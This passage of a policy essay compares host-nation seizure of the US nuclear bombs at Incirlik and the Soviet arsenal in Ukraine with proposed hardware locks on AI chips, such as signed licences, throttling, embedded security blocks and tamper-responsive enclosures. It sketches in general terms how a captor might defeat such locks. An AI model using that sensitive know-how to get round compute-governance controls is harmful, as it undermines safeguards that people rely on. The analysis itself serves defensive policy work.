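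Informed Comment points out that even if the locks had kept Turkish engineers from producing a nuclear explosion, a government with enough time could still have used the nuclear material to spread radiation, which a coded lock does not prevent.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Let's get our nuclear weapons out of Turkey* asked what would have happened if the Turkish commander had told his troops around the base to turn their guns on the Americans guarding the bunkers. The question was reasonable in July 2016 because the commander and his troops were already in place, and he was allegedly part of the plot. The article also imagined protesters overrunning the base, as Iranians had turned on Americans in 1979. A crowd could not easily open a vault, but it could force the guards to choose between shooting civilians and letting them reach the shelters.

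Van's behaviour is some evidence against the first scenario, because when the coup failed he asked the Americans for protection instead of attacking them. But a single case can't show what another commander would do, particularly one who had already broken with the United States.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called it an "unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs. Laicie Heeley, who co-wrote the study, said that leaving them at Incirlik was "a roll of the dice". The study recommended removing all B61s from Europe, as Kristensen had in 2005. Both therefore had reasons beyond the coup attempt for wanting the bombs out of Turkey, though this does not make their point about Incirlik wrong.

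Some later advocates of removal held more conventional views on defence. Richard Haass, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former State Department official, called for it in October 2017. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies described Turkey as "a doubtful ally" in Proto Thema's *Should the US pull its nuclear weapons out of Turkey* (2017). In January 2017, the Turkish defence minister had made a veiled threat about access to Incirlik after the United States withheld air support for a Turkish operation in Syria.

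The case for keeping the bombs in Turkey was mainly about the alliance. According to Woolf, supporters argued that withdrawing American weapons from Europe could disrupt nuclear sharing and weaken confidence in the United States, especially among NATO's newer members near Russia. Moving the bombs from Turkey to another ally might also make Turkey doubt the American commitment to its defence, and the new host would have to agree to take them. Alkis, in *Türkiye, NATO and Extended Deterrence*, finds that Turkey remains important to NATO's southern nuclear posture, though he thinks its pursuit of strategic autonomy makes it less predictable.

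The military case for keeping the bombs at Incirlik was weak. Turkey did not let the United States permanently base fighters there, so in a war American aircraft would have had to fly in to collect the bombs, or other aircraft would have had to take them elsewhere. Woolf wrote that Turkey had no nuclear-capable aircraft of its own. Kristensen disagreed, citing the US Air Force, which told Congress in 2010 that Turkish F-16s had a nuclear mission. Even so, Incirlik was mostly a storage site, and bombs kept in Italy or the United States could have served much of the same purpose.

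The political argument was stronger. Kristensen replied that the United States had removed its bombs from Greece in 2001 and from England about five years later, and that no other host had demanded a withdrawal. But those withdrawals did not follow a public dispute about whether the host might steal the bombs. Turkey itself is a better precedent. By Kristensen's own figures, Incirlik had 90 bombs in 2000, 40 of them for delivery by Turkish aircraft, and the United States shipped those 40 home in about 2005, so a gradual, quiet reduction there was evidently possible.

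By 2016 it was much harder to withdraw the bombs quietly. If the United States had removed them soon after the coup attempt, Erdoğan could have taken it as proof that Washington distrusted him or had sided with the plotters. The alliance argument was therefore a fairly good reason not to remove the bombs abruptly, but a poor reason to have kept them there during the calmer years before.

### Evacuation planning in October 2019

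On 9 October 2019 Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in Syria that had fought alongside the United States. US-Turkish relations became so bad that, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *It's Time To Get U.S. Nukes Out Of Turkey*, a senior Republican senator suggested suspending Turkey from NATO and the secretary of state implied he was ready to use force against Turkey. Erdoğan had also recently complained about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying of Turkey's lack of nuclear weapons, "This I cannot accept."

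The *New York Times* then reported that American officials had spent a weekend reviewing plans to evacuate the bombs from Incirlik. One senior official said the weapons were now "essentially Erdogan's hostages". Flying them out would in effect end the alliance with Turkey, but leaving them there would prolong a danger the United States should have removed years earlier.

The locks do little to solve this problem. A government that cannot detonate the bombs can still hold them hostage, because its leverage comes from what their owner would do to recover or protect them. Officials in Washington evidently felt this pressure in 2019, even though Turkey had not touched any of the bombs.

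Kristensen had heard of several such reviews since 2016, along with a lively internal debate. Satellite photographs also suggest that the Air Force had practised. They show a C-17 transport aircraft outside the gate of the nuclear area, surrounded by armoured vehicles, in December 2017 and again in March 2019. Two of the 2017 photographs, taken moments apart, appear to show guards escorting a weapons trailer out through the gate towards the aircraft's open ramp. Kristensen could not tell whether these were drills or real movements of bombs.

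The military had meanwhile sent more guards. An extra security squadron came from Aviano in Italy because of "regional turmoil and government instability", according to an Air Force source. Military police from the Ohio National Guard reportedly came too.

Kristensen argued that by waiting so long, the United States had given itself an unnecessarily stark choice between securing its bombs and seeming to abandon Turkey. He counted room for 96 more bombs in active vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but he expected public opposition there and thought the bombs were more likely to return to the United States. In Proto Thema's *US must urgently relocate nuclear weapons in Turkey's Incirlik* (2019), Chuck Wald, a retired general and former deputy commander of American forces in Europe, also questioned whether American and NATO forces should stay at the base.

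Informed Comment argued that removing the bombs would require Turkey's help. Trying to remove them against Turkish wishes would have risked starting the confrontation Washington was trying to avoid. Kristensen warned the United States to act before it had to evacuate the weapons "under fire".

### The bombs in Turkey since 2019

Every figure for the number of nuclear weapons at Incirlik is an outside estimate. Kristensen still put the number at about 50 in October 2019, and by early 2026 he and his colleagues estimated 20 to 30.

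It is unclear when or why the other bombs left. The analysts attribute the decline in Europe since 2009 partly to less working storage space at Incirlik and Aviano. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that 20 bombs are in Turkey but also mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States removed them all after the coup attempt. Kristensen rejected such rumours in 2019, when Air Force sources confirmed that weapons were still there. Some bombs may have left on the C-17s in the satellite photographs, but the lower estimate could equally reflect a change in the analysts' assumptions.

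American officials have continued to act as if Incirlik has a nuclear role. In July 2023, leaders of the Air Force office in Europe that handles nuclear deterrence visited the base to discuss its "surety mission", a term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. Construction has also taken place at storage sites in Turkey.

Kristensen wrote in 2019 that sending the new B61-12 bomb to Incirlik would recommit the United States to keeping nuclear weapons in Turkey. According to Kristensen and Korda, the United States finished deploying the B61-12 in 2024, and it is now the only type of U.S. nuclear bomb in Europe. If there are still bombs at Incirlik, the United States has chosen to put new ones there since the coup attempt and the 2019 review. That would suggest that officials found the risk tolerable or thought withdrawal would be worse.

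The war with Iran in 2026 also put the bombs at Incirlik at risk of a missile strike, which a coded lock can't protect them from. NATO forces shot down two Iranian ballistic missiles over Turkey in early March. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sirens Heard at Incirlik Air Base, Key NATO Facility in South Türkiye* describes a red alert at the base a few days later, after the United States announced it was closing its consulate in Adana.

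The attacks also led people to ask who controlled Incirlik. On 18 March Turkey officially stated that the base and everything built on it were Turkish property. TRT World's *How Türkiye retains full control over Incirlik Air Base in Adana* (2026) quotes the statement as placing "all security and overall control under Turkish authorities". This probably expresses Turkey's legal position as the host, which is also roughly what the Americans told General Van in 2016. Taken literally, though, it would include the American guards at the vaults, and a Turkish government that wanted to enter the nuclear area could cite the same principle.

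American forces remain at the base. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, toured it on 18 May 2026, and the visit highlighted the work of the US Air Force wing stationed there, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. and NATO evaluate Türkiye's Incirlik Air Base role in missile defense* (2026). In August the retired American colonel Douglas Macgregor said he had advised President Donald Trump to remove the nuclear weapons from Turkey, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'li albaydan Trump'a Türkiye'deki nükleer silahlar için tavsiye* (2026). Son Dakika's *İncirlik Üssü önünde ABD askerlerine soğuk duş* (2026) reports that on 23 November a group of pro-Palestinian women outside the gates shouted at American personnel that they were murderers and unwelcome, and that the Americans drove away.

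## Ukraine, 1991 to 1994: weapons on its soil, codes in Moscow

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, while Moscow kept the means of launching it. Ukraine's own soldiers were guarding the warheads by mid-1993 at the latest, whereas a Turkish government that wanted the American bombs at Incirlik would have had to storm a guarded vault. The last warheads did not leave Ukraine until 1996. Ukraine also had engineers who had designed some of the missiles and their guidance systems. No NATO host has had foreign weapons in its own hands for so long. Ukraine is therefore the best available test of how well central control holds up against a capable host that has time to try to defeat it.

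### Who controlled what

*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history based on archives in the former Soviet republics, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukraine with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons. The tactical weapons included artillery shells, mines and bombs for use on or near a battlefield. Their number is uncertain, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a range of 2,650 to 4,200. Of the intercontinental missiles, 130 were Russian-made SS-19s with six warheads each, and 46 were SS-24s with ten each, built at the Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine.

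The Soviet Union had built its missile forces as a single system, with long underground cables running to Moscow, and the new states could not simply divide it along their borders. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that the Russian President used a briefcase-sized unit to authorise a strike, and that Mikhail Gorbachev had handed it to Boris Yeltsin on 25 December 1991. The unit needed a physical key and a six-digit code. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn, 2016) describes how the warheads had their own electronic locks, and systems that resisted a bypass and raised an alert if anyone attempted one.

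Writers on Ukraine often use "launch codes" for both the release order and the enabling codes, so it is hard to tell exactly what Ukraine lacked. The Cato Institute quotes an official American history that places "preplanned launch codes" in the rocket army's underground command centres, presumably on Ukrainian soil. The same history says nobody disputed Moscow's authority to launch. If this is right, Moscow's control depended more on the central system that activated a launch, and on officers who would not act without it, than on keeping every code out of Ukraine.

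Those officers' loyalties were changing. In April 1992 Ukraine's President, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered his defence ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which covered everything except the power to launch. Kyiv paid and housed the troops and asked them to swear loyalty to Ukraine. Two technical units holding more than 600 of the bombers' weapons took the oath in May 1992, according to *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* (Dubinin, 2018), a memoir by Russia's chief negotiator on the weapons. The bomber crews also took the oath. The top missile commanders stayed under the old Soviet oath until early 1994, according to Budjeryn.

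Historians have only recently worked out who guarded the stored warheads. Budjeryn wrote in an earlier book that the central stores remained under Moscow. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on that book, corrected this. In it, Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who had worked on the negotiations, recalled Ukrainian officials saying in 1993 that only Ukrainian personnel ran the stores. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him. They had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts to act responsibly, largely because they had served together. Budjeryn accepted the correction, citing a memoir by a former missile commander in Ukraine who dates the change to 1992. Dubinin gives July 1993 as the date of the order for the missile army's technical units to take the oath, so the transfer may have happened in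 stages.

Custody therefore passed to Ukraine without anyone moving a warhead or attacking a storage site. Many of the Soviet guards lived in Ukraine and depended on it for their wages after 1992, whereas American guards in Turkey would go home at the end of their tours.

### Kravchuk's veto

Ukraine's leaders worried at first about a launch they did not want. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (April 1993), Serhij Semenets, a member of parliament's disarmament commission, pointed out that Russia could fire missiles from Ukraine without asking, and that the United States would then retaliate against Ukraine. Albert Wohlstetter had predicted in 1961 that NATO countries hosting similar weapons might come to insist on a code of their own.

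In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian President would decide on nuclear use "by agreement" with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's President Kravchuk wanted a technical guarantee, a "blocking button". At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council on 2 April 1992, Yakov Aizenberg, head of the missile guidance firm Khartron, said that nobody could build one into the command system without Russia's consent. A week later Ukraine's parliament nevertheless called for "technical means" to prevent a launch.

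Kravchuk had to settle for a veto by telephone. Any launch order from Moscow would go through the rocket army's headquarters in Vinnytsia, where the commander, General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, was supposed to call Kravchuk before passing it on. The two men shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order without it. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would leave Ukraine without Kravchuk's approval. But nothing physically stopped Mikhtyuk from going ahead without it, so the veto depended on his choosing to obey Kravchuk over Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

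Lawmakers also discussed cruder methods, including electronic barriers on the communication lines and dumping sand on the missile silos. Either was presumably much easier than learning to launch a missile. A host with physical access can stop a weapon from working long before it can use one, and central codes do little to prevent this.

### Did Ukraine try to take over the launch systems?

In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry told Western embassies that the government claimed to own the warheads' components but had refrained from trying to gain control of the weapons. But in a TIME article, apparently from 1993, senior Russian officers said Ukraine was "going all out" to break the codes, especially those for the cruise missiles and bombs. *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (Budjeryn, 2016, republished by Euromaidan Press) says that the Russian military and Western intelligence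 registered a few attempts in mid-1993. Robin Möser, a historian who also took part in the 2025 forum, says that Ukraine never attempted to acquire operational control.

Some work on the controls probably took place. The Russian officers had an obvious interest in alarming Washington, but that does not explain the reports from Western agencies. Still, engineers designing a blocking button would have needed to study much of the same equipment as engineers trying to launch the missiles, so the two projects could have looked alike from outside. None of these accounts describes an attempt in enough detail to tell which it was.

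### Estimates of the time to independent control

An often repeated estimate is that Ukraine could have taken control in 12 to 18 months. Budjeryn's 2016 article attributes it to Western analysts, citing a 1993 work by DeWing, and describes it as the time needed to break the Russian authorisation codes and establish full operational control of the arsenal. The article does not say how many engineers DeWing assumed or whether he allowed for Russian interference. *Ukraine: Independent Nuclear Weapons Capability Rising*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, apparently also by DeWing, predicted that Ukraine would build an independent force around its 46 SS-24s.

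Other people gave very different figures:

| Who made the estimate | Time | What Ukraine would achieve | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the Russian General Staff, quoted by Dubinin | Already achieved by 1993 | The ability to use the bombers' weapons | Loyal crews and technicians are enough |
| Senior Russian officers, quoted by TIME | 6 months to a year | Deciphering the electronic codes | An all-out effort |
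| DeWing, cited by Budjeryn | 12 to 18 months | Full operational control of the arsenal | Ukraine has the technology to break the codes |
| Leonid Kuchma, Ukraine's President from July 1994, quoted by Dubinin | Within ten years, at a cost of $160–200 billion | Making its own warheads | Ukraine builds the whole production cycle |
| Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, quoted by Dubinin | "Many decades" | Becoming a nuclear power | Ukraine needs research facilities, specialists and infrastructure like Russia's |

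The shorter estimates are for making existing weapons work and the longer ones are for replacing them, so all of them can be roughly right, except perhaps Kolesnikov's. According to Budjeryn, the Russian military had disabled the cruise missiles' targeting early on, so a loyal crew could have taken off with missiles it could not aim. Politics probably affected the figures too. Kuchma gave his estimate while asking parliament to give up the weapons, and it is 80 to 100 times the Ukrainian government's own minimum estimate of $2 billion for a weapons programme.

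If DeWing was right, a determined effort beginning with Kravchuk's order of April 1992 could have succeeded before the settlement of January 1994, about 21 months later, so the codes alone cannot explain why Ukraine never gained control. But DeWing's estimate does not account for what Russia might have done in the meantime. During an earlier dispute over the tactical weapons, Russian officials had threatened that those left in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to an American intelligence report that Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar of nuclear policy, quotes in the 2025 forum.

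The intercontinental missiles would also have been a poor deterrent against Russia, even under Ukrainian control. They were designed to hit the United States and had a range of 5,000 to 10,000 kilometres. Budjeryn writes that Ukraine could conceivably have retargeted them, but only on the Russian Far East. The cruise missiles could have reached European Russia, which would explain why the Russian officers worried most about them.

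### Maintenance as a second form of control

Even if Ukraine had broken the codes, it would still have had to keep the weapons in working order. Warheads need regular servicing by specialists, and Dubinin writes that emergency work had to take place at the factory that made them. All of those factories were in Russia. Ukraine had no site for testing warheads or missiles. It mined uranium but could not enrich it or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also lacked early-warning systems and the satellite measurements needed to aim missiles accurately.

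Missiles had a warranted life of about seven to ten years, during which the manufacturer supplied parts and maintenance. The SS-19s had arrived in the early 1980s, so by 1993 they were at or near the end of that period. The SS-24s had arrived in 1988, so their warranties would end between 1995 and 1998. The SS-19s could still work after their warranties ended, but without the manufacturer Ukraine would have been less sure each year whether they were safe and reliable.

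Russia also depended on Ukraine for missile maintenance, because it needed Pivdenmash to service the Ukrainian-made missiles on Russian territory, especially the heavy SS-18s. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer at the associated Pivdenne bureau, suggested at the April 1992 meeting that Ukraine trade this service for Russian maintenance of its warheads. Sinovets argues that Russia later used the START II treaty to undermine Ukraine's missile industry and end Russia's dependence on it. The treaty, which Russia and the United States signed in January 1993, moved Russia away from the multiple-warhead missiles that Ukraine made.

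Both sides also used maintenance as leverage in the negotiations. In January 1993 Russia offered to keep servicing the warheads if Ukraine gave Russian specialists access and security. Ukraine's counterproposal would have required Russia to recognise Ukrainian ownership of the warheads. Missile experts from the two countries quickly drafted an agreement on servicing the missiles, but according to Dubinin, Kyiv refused to sign it. TIME reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles, and that the Russians feared the missiles were deteriorating.

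This made a maintenance cutoff risky for the supplier. An accident would have hurt Ukraine most, but Russia was next door and did not want unsafe warheads there. Vitaliy Kataev, a senior figure in Russia's defence industry, was less worried. He thought Moscow should leave Ukraine with its missiles and the cost of maintaining them, and expected that by the end of the 1990s Ukrainians would beg others to take them away.

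A code constrains a host most at the start, whereas a lack of maintenance hardly matters in the first months and becomes serious over several years. Ukraine could perhaps have had a period after 1993 when it had broken the codes and most of the weapons still worked. That might be long enough to threaten a neighbour during one crisis, but it would not support a lasting deterrent. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament and one of the few open advocates of a Ukrainian deterrent, accepted this. His 1993 plan to keep the SS-24s depended on close nuclear cooperation with Russia, and he wanted to deter the United States.

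### How the weapons left

Ukraine sent its tactical weapons to Russia first. Kravchuk stopped the shipments in late February 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. According to Budjeryn's 2022 history, they resumed on 10 April, after Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed on how to verify the destruction. According to Sinovets's summary of Budjeryn's book, the Ukrainian defence ministry resumed them without the consent of the country's civilian leaders, because it was still heavily under Russian influence. All the tactical weapons had left Ukraine by May 1992.

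Removing the strategic weapons took much longer. In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, but parliament delayed ratification. In September 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents met at Massandra in Crimea to agree on removing the warheads within 24 months. Dubinin writes that one of Kravchuk's advisers then altered the document by hand, crossing out "all" and limiting the promise to warheads "falling under the treaty". The change might have let Ukraine keep the SS-24s. Russia annulled the Massandra document. In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified the START I arms-reduction treaty on terms that covered only 36 percent of the launch vehicles and 42 percent of the warheads, and Washington and Moscow rejected those terms.

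The United States had by then joined the talks. On 14 January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a trilateral statement:

- Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling.
- Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, as payment for the uranium in the warheads. A secret annex extended this to the tactical weapons that had already left.
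- The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance towards the work, and would help pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers in Ukraine.
- Russia, the United States and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Budjeryn puts the compensation to Ukraine at more than $1 billion. In August 1994, Kuchma tried and failed to keep the 46 SS-24s with conventional warheads. Ukraine joined the treaty that December and received the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum on the same day. Almost 100 trains carried about 5,000 weapons to Russia, and the last nuclear warheads left in May or June 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022.

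### How much the codes contributed

Budjeryn gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty more credit than most scholars do. Under the treaty, only states that had built and exploded a device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others are non-nuclear. It had no category for a "temporary" nuclear power, or for a state that owned weapons it did not mean to use. Ukraine therefore had to justify itself, while the United States and Russia could present their threats of isolation as enforcement of a rule. Her argument explains well why Ukraine's compromise proposals kept failing, but it is less clear what the treaty would have achieved without two powerful governments behind it or the Western loans that Ukraine's collapsing economy needed.

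Her argument also depends on Ukraine never having seriously wanted a deterrent. In the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, she calls those who did "very few and very marginal". But *Proliferation and Nonproliferation in Ukraine*, a US Army study from the time, found both the public and the elite increasingly inclined during 1993 to keep control of the weapons. Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, writes that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. Sinovets also suggests that the dismantling plant he asked the United States to fund could have let Ukraine rebuild warheads in an emergency. These findings make it less certain that Ukraine would have given up the weapons regardless of the controls on them, though they do not show that it had decided to keep them.

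Moscow's control of the launch system also affected Ukraine's policy before anyone could have tried to break the codes. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty, said the technology would tie any Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's: "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence." The weapons also gave Moscow a reason to keep commanding troops inside Ukraine, so the strongest supporters of independence initially wanted the weapons gone. Some of them changed their minds after independence and came to see the arsenal as insurance against Russia.

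The tactical weapons give some idea of what might have happened with weaker locks. Budjeryn wrote that all of them had permissive action links, but Sinovets cites General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate responsible for warheads, as saying that Russia's own forces did not have a full set of the links until 1993. If Russian commanders were unsure about the locks in Ukraine, that would help explain why they removed the tactical weapons within months and left the strategic ones for years. But tactical weapons were also easier to move and steal, and Gorbachev had already promised the United States that he would reduce them, so the locks were at most one reason for the hurry.

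The codes probably mattered most because of the delay they imposed. If Ukraine had decided to keep the weapons, it would have needed a year or more to make them usable, and Russia and the United States would likely have noticed. This gave the two countries time to threaten Ukraine and to pay it. They still had to do both, because Ukraine could refuse to give up the missiles even though it could not fire them. The parliamentarian Yuri Kostenko said in 1993 that Russia had the launch button but could not remove the weapons "without military force".

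Delay might not have been enough against a more frightened government. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war, and Pifer thinks the negotiations could well have ended differently if Ukrainian leaders had seriously expected an invasion.

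## Proposed locks for AI chips

Ukraine would have needed a year or more to make its missiles usable without Moscow. But a government that seized a data centre full of today's AI chips could probably use them almost immediately, because anyone who has an ordinary chip can run it. Most of the proposed locks would make each chip require fresh approval from outside. Stopping a captor from removing that requirement is harder.

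Related technology is already widely used. Hardware security keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones and lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to the think tank CNAS (2024). But Google controls those data centres, whereas a lock on a seized chip has to withstand people who control the building, the power supply and the network.

Proposals for AI treaties differ on which locks to use. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four include kill switches, three include offline licences, and only one would gather chips into monitored sites, with kill switches but no offline licences. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power to a whole site, which they consider reliable because the operator can do it from a single point. But a host that has taken over the site can turn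 the power back on, so the chips still need a lock that keeps them from working once power returns.

### An offline licence, step by step

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out how to add licences to existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip. A regulator digitally signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so someone who reads it out of a captured chip still can't create a valid licence.

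1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator can also ask about the owner, the location and the purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It then signs the file.
3. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. The firmware then looks for a licence with the right chip number, a valid signature, a sensible allowance and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
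4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if there is none it does no further work.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles per second would use up in just under six days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. A cycle count can't be used to distinguish a weather simulation from a forbidden training run, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to disable the chip altogether.

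A chip could store several licences to avoid interruptions, but its owner might stockpile them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones. Without this check, a government planning to seize a site could ask for extra licences months earlier and give an innocent reason.

Firmware was attractive because it could be deployed quickly. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that in the best case an update could reach both new and already sold chips within a year. He expected a version built into hardware to take two to four years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, appeared to have the necessary security features, though it was unclear whether it had enough protected memory to record used licences.

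He concedes that a firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attack, but such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Stealing the manufacturer's signing key would help a captor much more, because the captor could then write firmware that ignores licences and load it onto every chip.

### What happens when the licence runs out

A lock could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a RAND design would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, a restriction similar to those Intel already puts on processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A seized site of 100,000 chips would then do about as much work as 1,000 normal ones.

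Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest letting unlicensed chips keep doing certain things, such as working in small groups or running programs that authorities have already approved as safe. They liken this to a bill of rights, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licences. But nobody can easily force a user to update these basic permissions, so a loophole in them could last as long as the chips do, and anyone who seized the chips could exploit it.

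Engineers could also slow the chip down in finer steps. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, four Princeton researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The effect depended on the task. Slowing one on-chip memory cut the speed of generating text by 80% but barely affected the reading of a prompt. Shrinking that memory instead slowed prompt reading and had little effect on text generation.

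The Princeton team mainly wanted to slow down a misbehaving AI model while people investigated, and it assumed that an attacker could not alter the chip. An 80% cut is a weak response to seizure because, if it applied equally to training, someone who seized 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 20,000.

### Many small locks in each chip

A firmware lock has a few critical points, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole lock. Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches instead spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, each of which checks licences independently. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

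Each block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip. The licensing authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block raises its usage allowance, which falls with each operation. An old licence does not work because it contains an old random number. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Each block also does a small but essential part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that work, and the chip's results become wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, then repeat the process on each additional chip. Reading a block would not help much, because in the main design it holds only a public key.

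Petrie also wants several kinds of block in each chip, in case one kind has an unexpected flaw. Some would use different cryptography, and others would use none, relying instead on a long list of secrets shared with the authority before the chip leaves a trusted facility.

He mainly considers a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A hostile host would be a state openly trying to unlock chips in its possession, and he calls defence against that the "ambitious" version of the problem. His argument that thousands of separate changes would be impractical still has some force against a state, but a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, or may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

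The design also has practical drawbacks. A fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Each renewal requires sending out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, apparently per chip, so a site with 100,000 chips would have to send about a gigabyte each time. The operator of an isolated data centre might worry that someone could hide stolen information in that traffic.

### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

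Petrie and Aarne also worked on a more elaborate lock, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals the AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a smaller computer called the guarantee processor. Ideally, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can therefore enforce rules about what kind of work the chip does as well as how much. It could, for example, block any training run above a certain size unless the developer had a licence. It could also provide remote attestation, a signed report of what the chip had done, without revealing the developer's secrets.

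Some of these rules could outlast a change of government. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments that bind a chip for a fixed period and that even its owner can't revoke. They also recommend tamper responses in case an untrusted jurisdiction seizes chips.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares places to put the guarantee processor. Putting it on the AI chip itself is the most secure option, because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter. But this requires years of work with the chip's manufacturer and does nothing for chips already in use. A faster option is to put it on a replacement network card, since the network card already handles data travelling to other machines. An attacker could separate a card from the AI chip more easily, so this version depends more on the enclosure.

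The enclosure's walls could contain a fine pattern of conductors. Cutting or piercing a wall changes its electrical properties, which sensors measure continuously. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone disconnects the machine. When the sensors detect a breach, the system erases its secret keys, including the one that signs its reports. It can also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

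Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects owners from a hacker or foreign government that wants to destroy their data centre. But inspectors who had just been expelled by a host could not send a command to destroy the chips either. They would have to wait for the host to break into the enclosures or for the licences to run out.

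Heat makes a sealed enclosure much harder to build for AI chips than for the small security devices that banks and others already use. A current AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Larger enclosures, such as one around a whole rack, are easier to fit, but an attacker could reach many chips by getting through one wall, and technicians can't open the enclosure to replace a broken part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can tolerate a few failures. False alarms would also have to be very rare if each one could destroy a working chip.

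An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be cheaper and need no battery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours this standard for treaties, by analogy with international seals and inspections of nuclear material. It makes sense against a country that wants to cheat in secret and expects further inspections, but it does little against open seizure, because a host that has expelled the inspectors doesn't care whether they would notice a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction and conclude that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that can disable the chip.

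They acknowledge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. As of 2025, IBM and a firm called Private Machines sold the four devices with the highest rating under a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM model, and the makers publish little about their defences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that mathematical proof, which can establish that some software is correct, is much less useful for physical defences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

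A lock that a state can break may still deny it most of a seized site's chips for a long time if it has to unlock each chip separately. If a skilled team took a day to defeat one chip's enclosure and a government had 100 such teams, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 100 days, and 100,000 chips would take almost three years. These figures are illustrative, and they would not apply if a method worked on many chips at once.

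### Model weights on a seized machine

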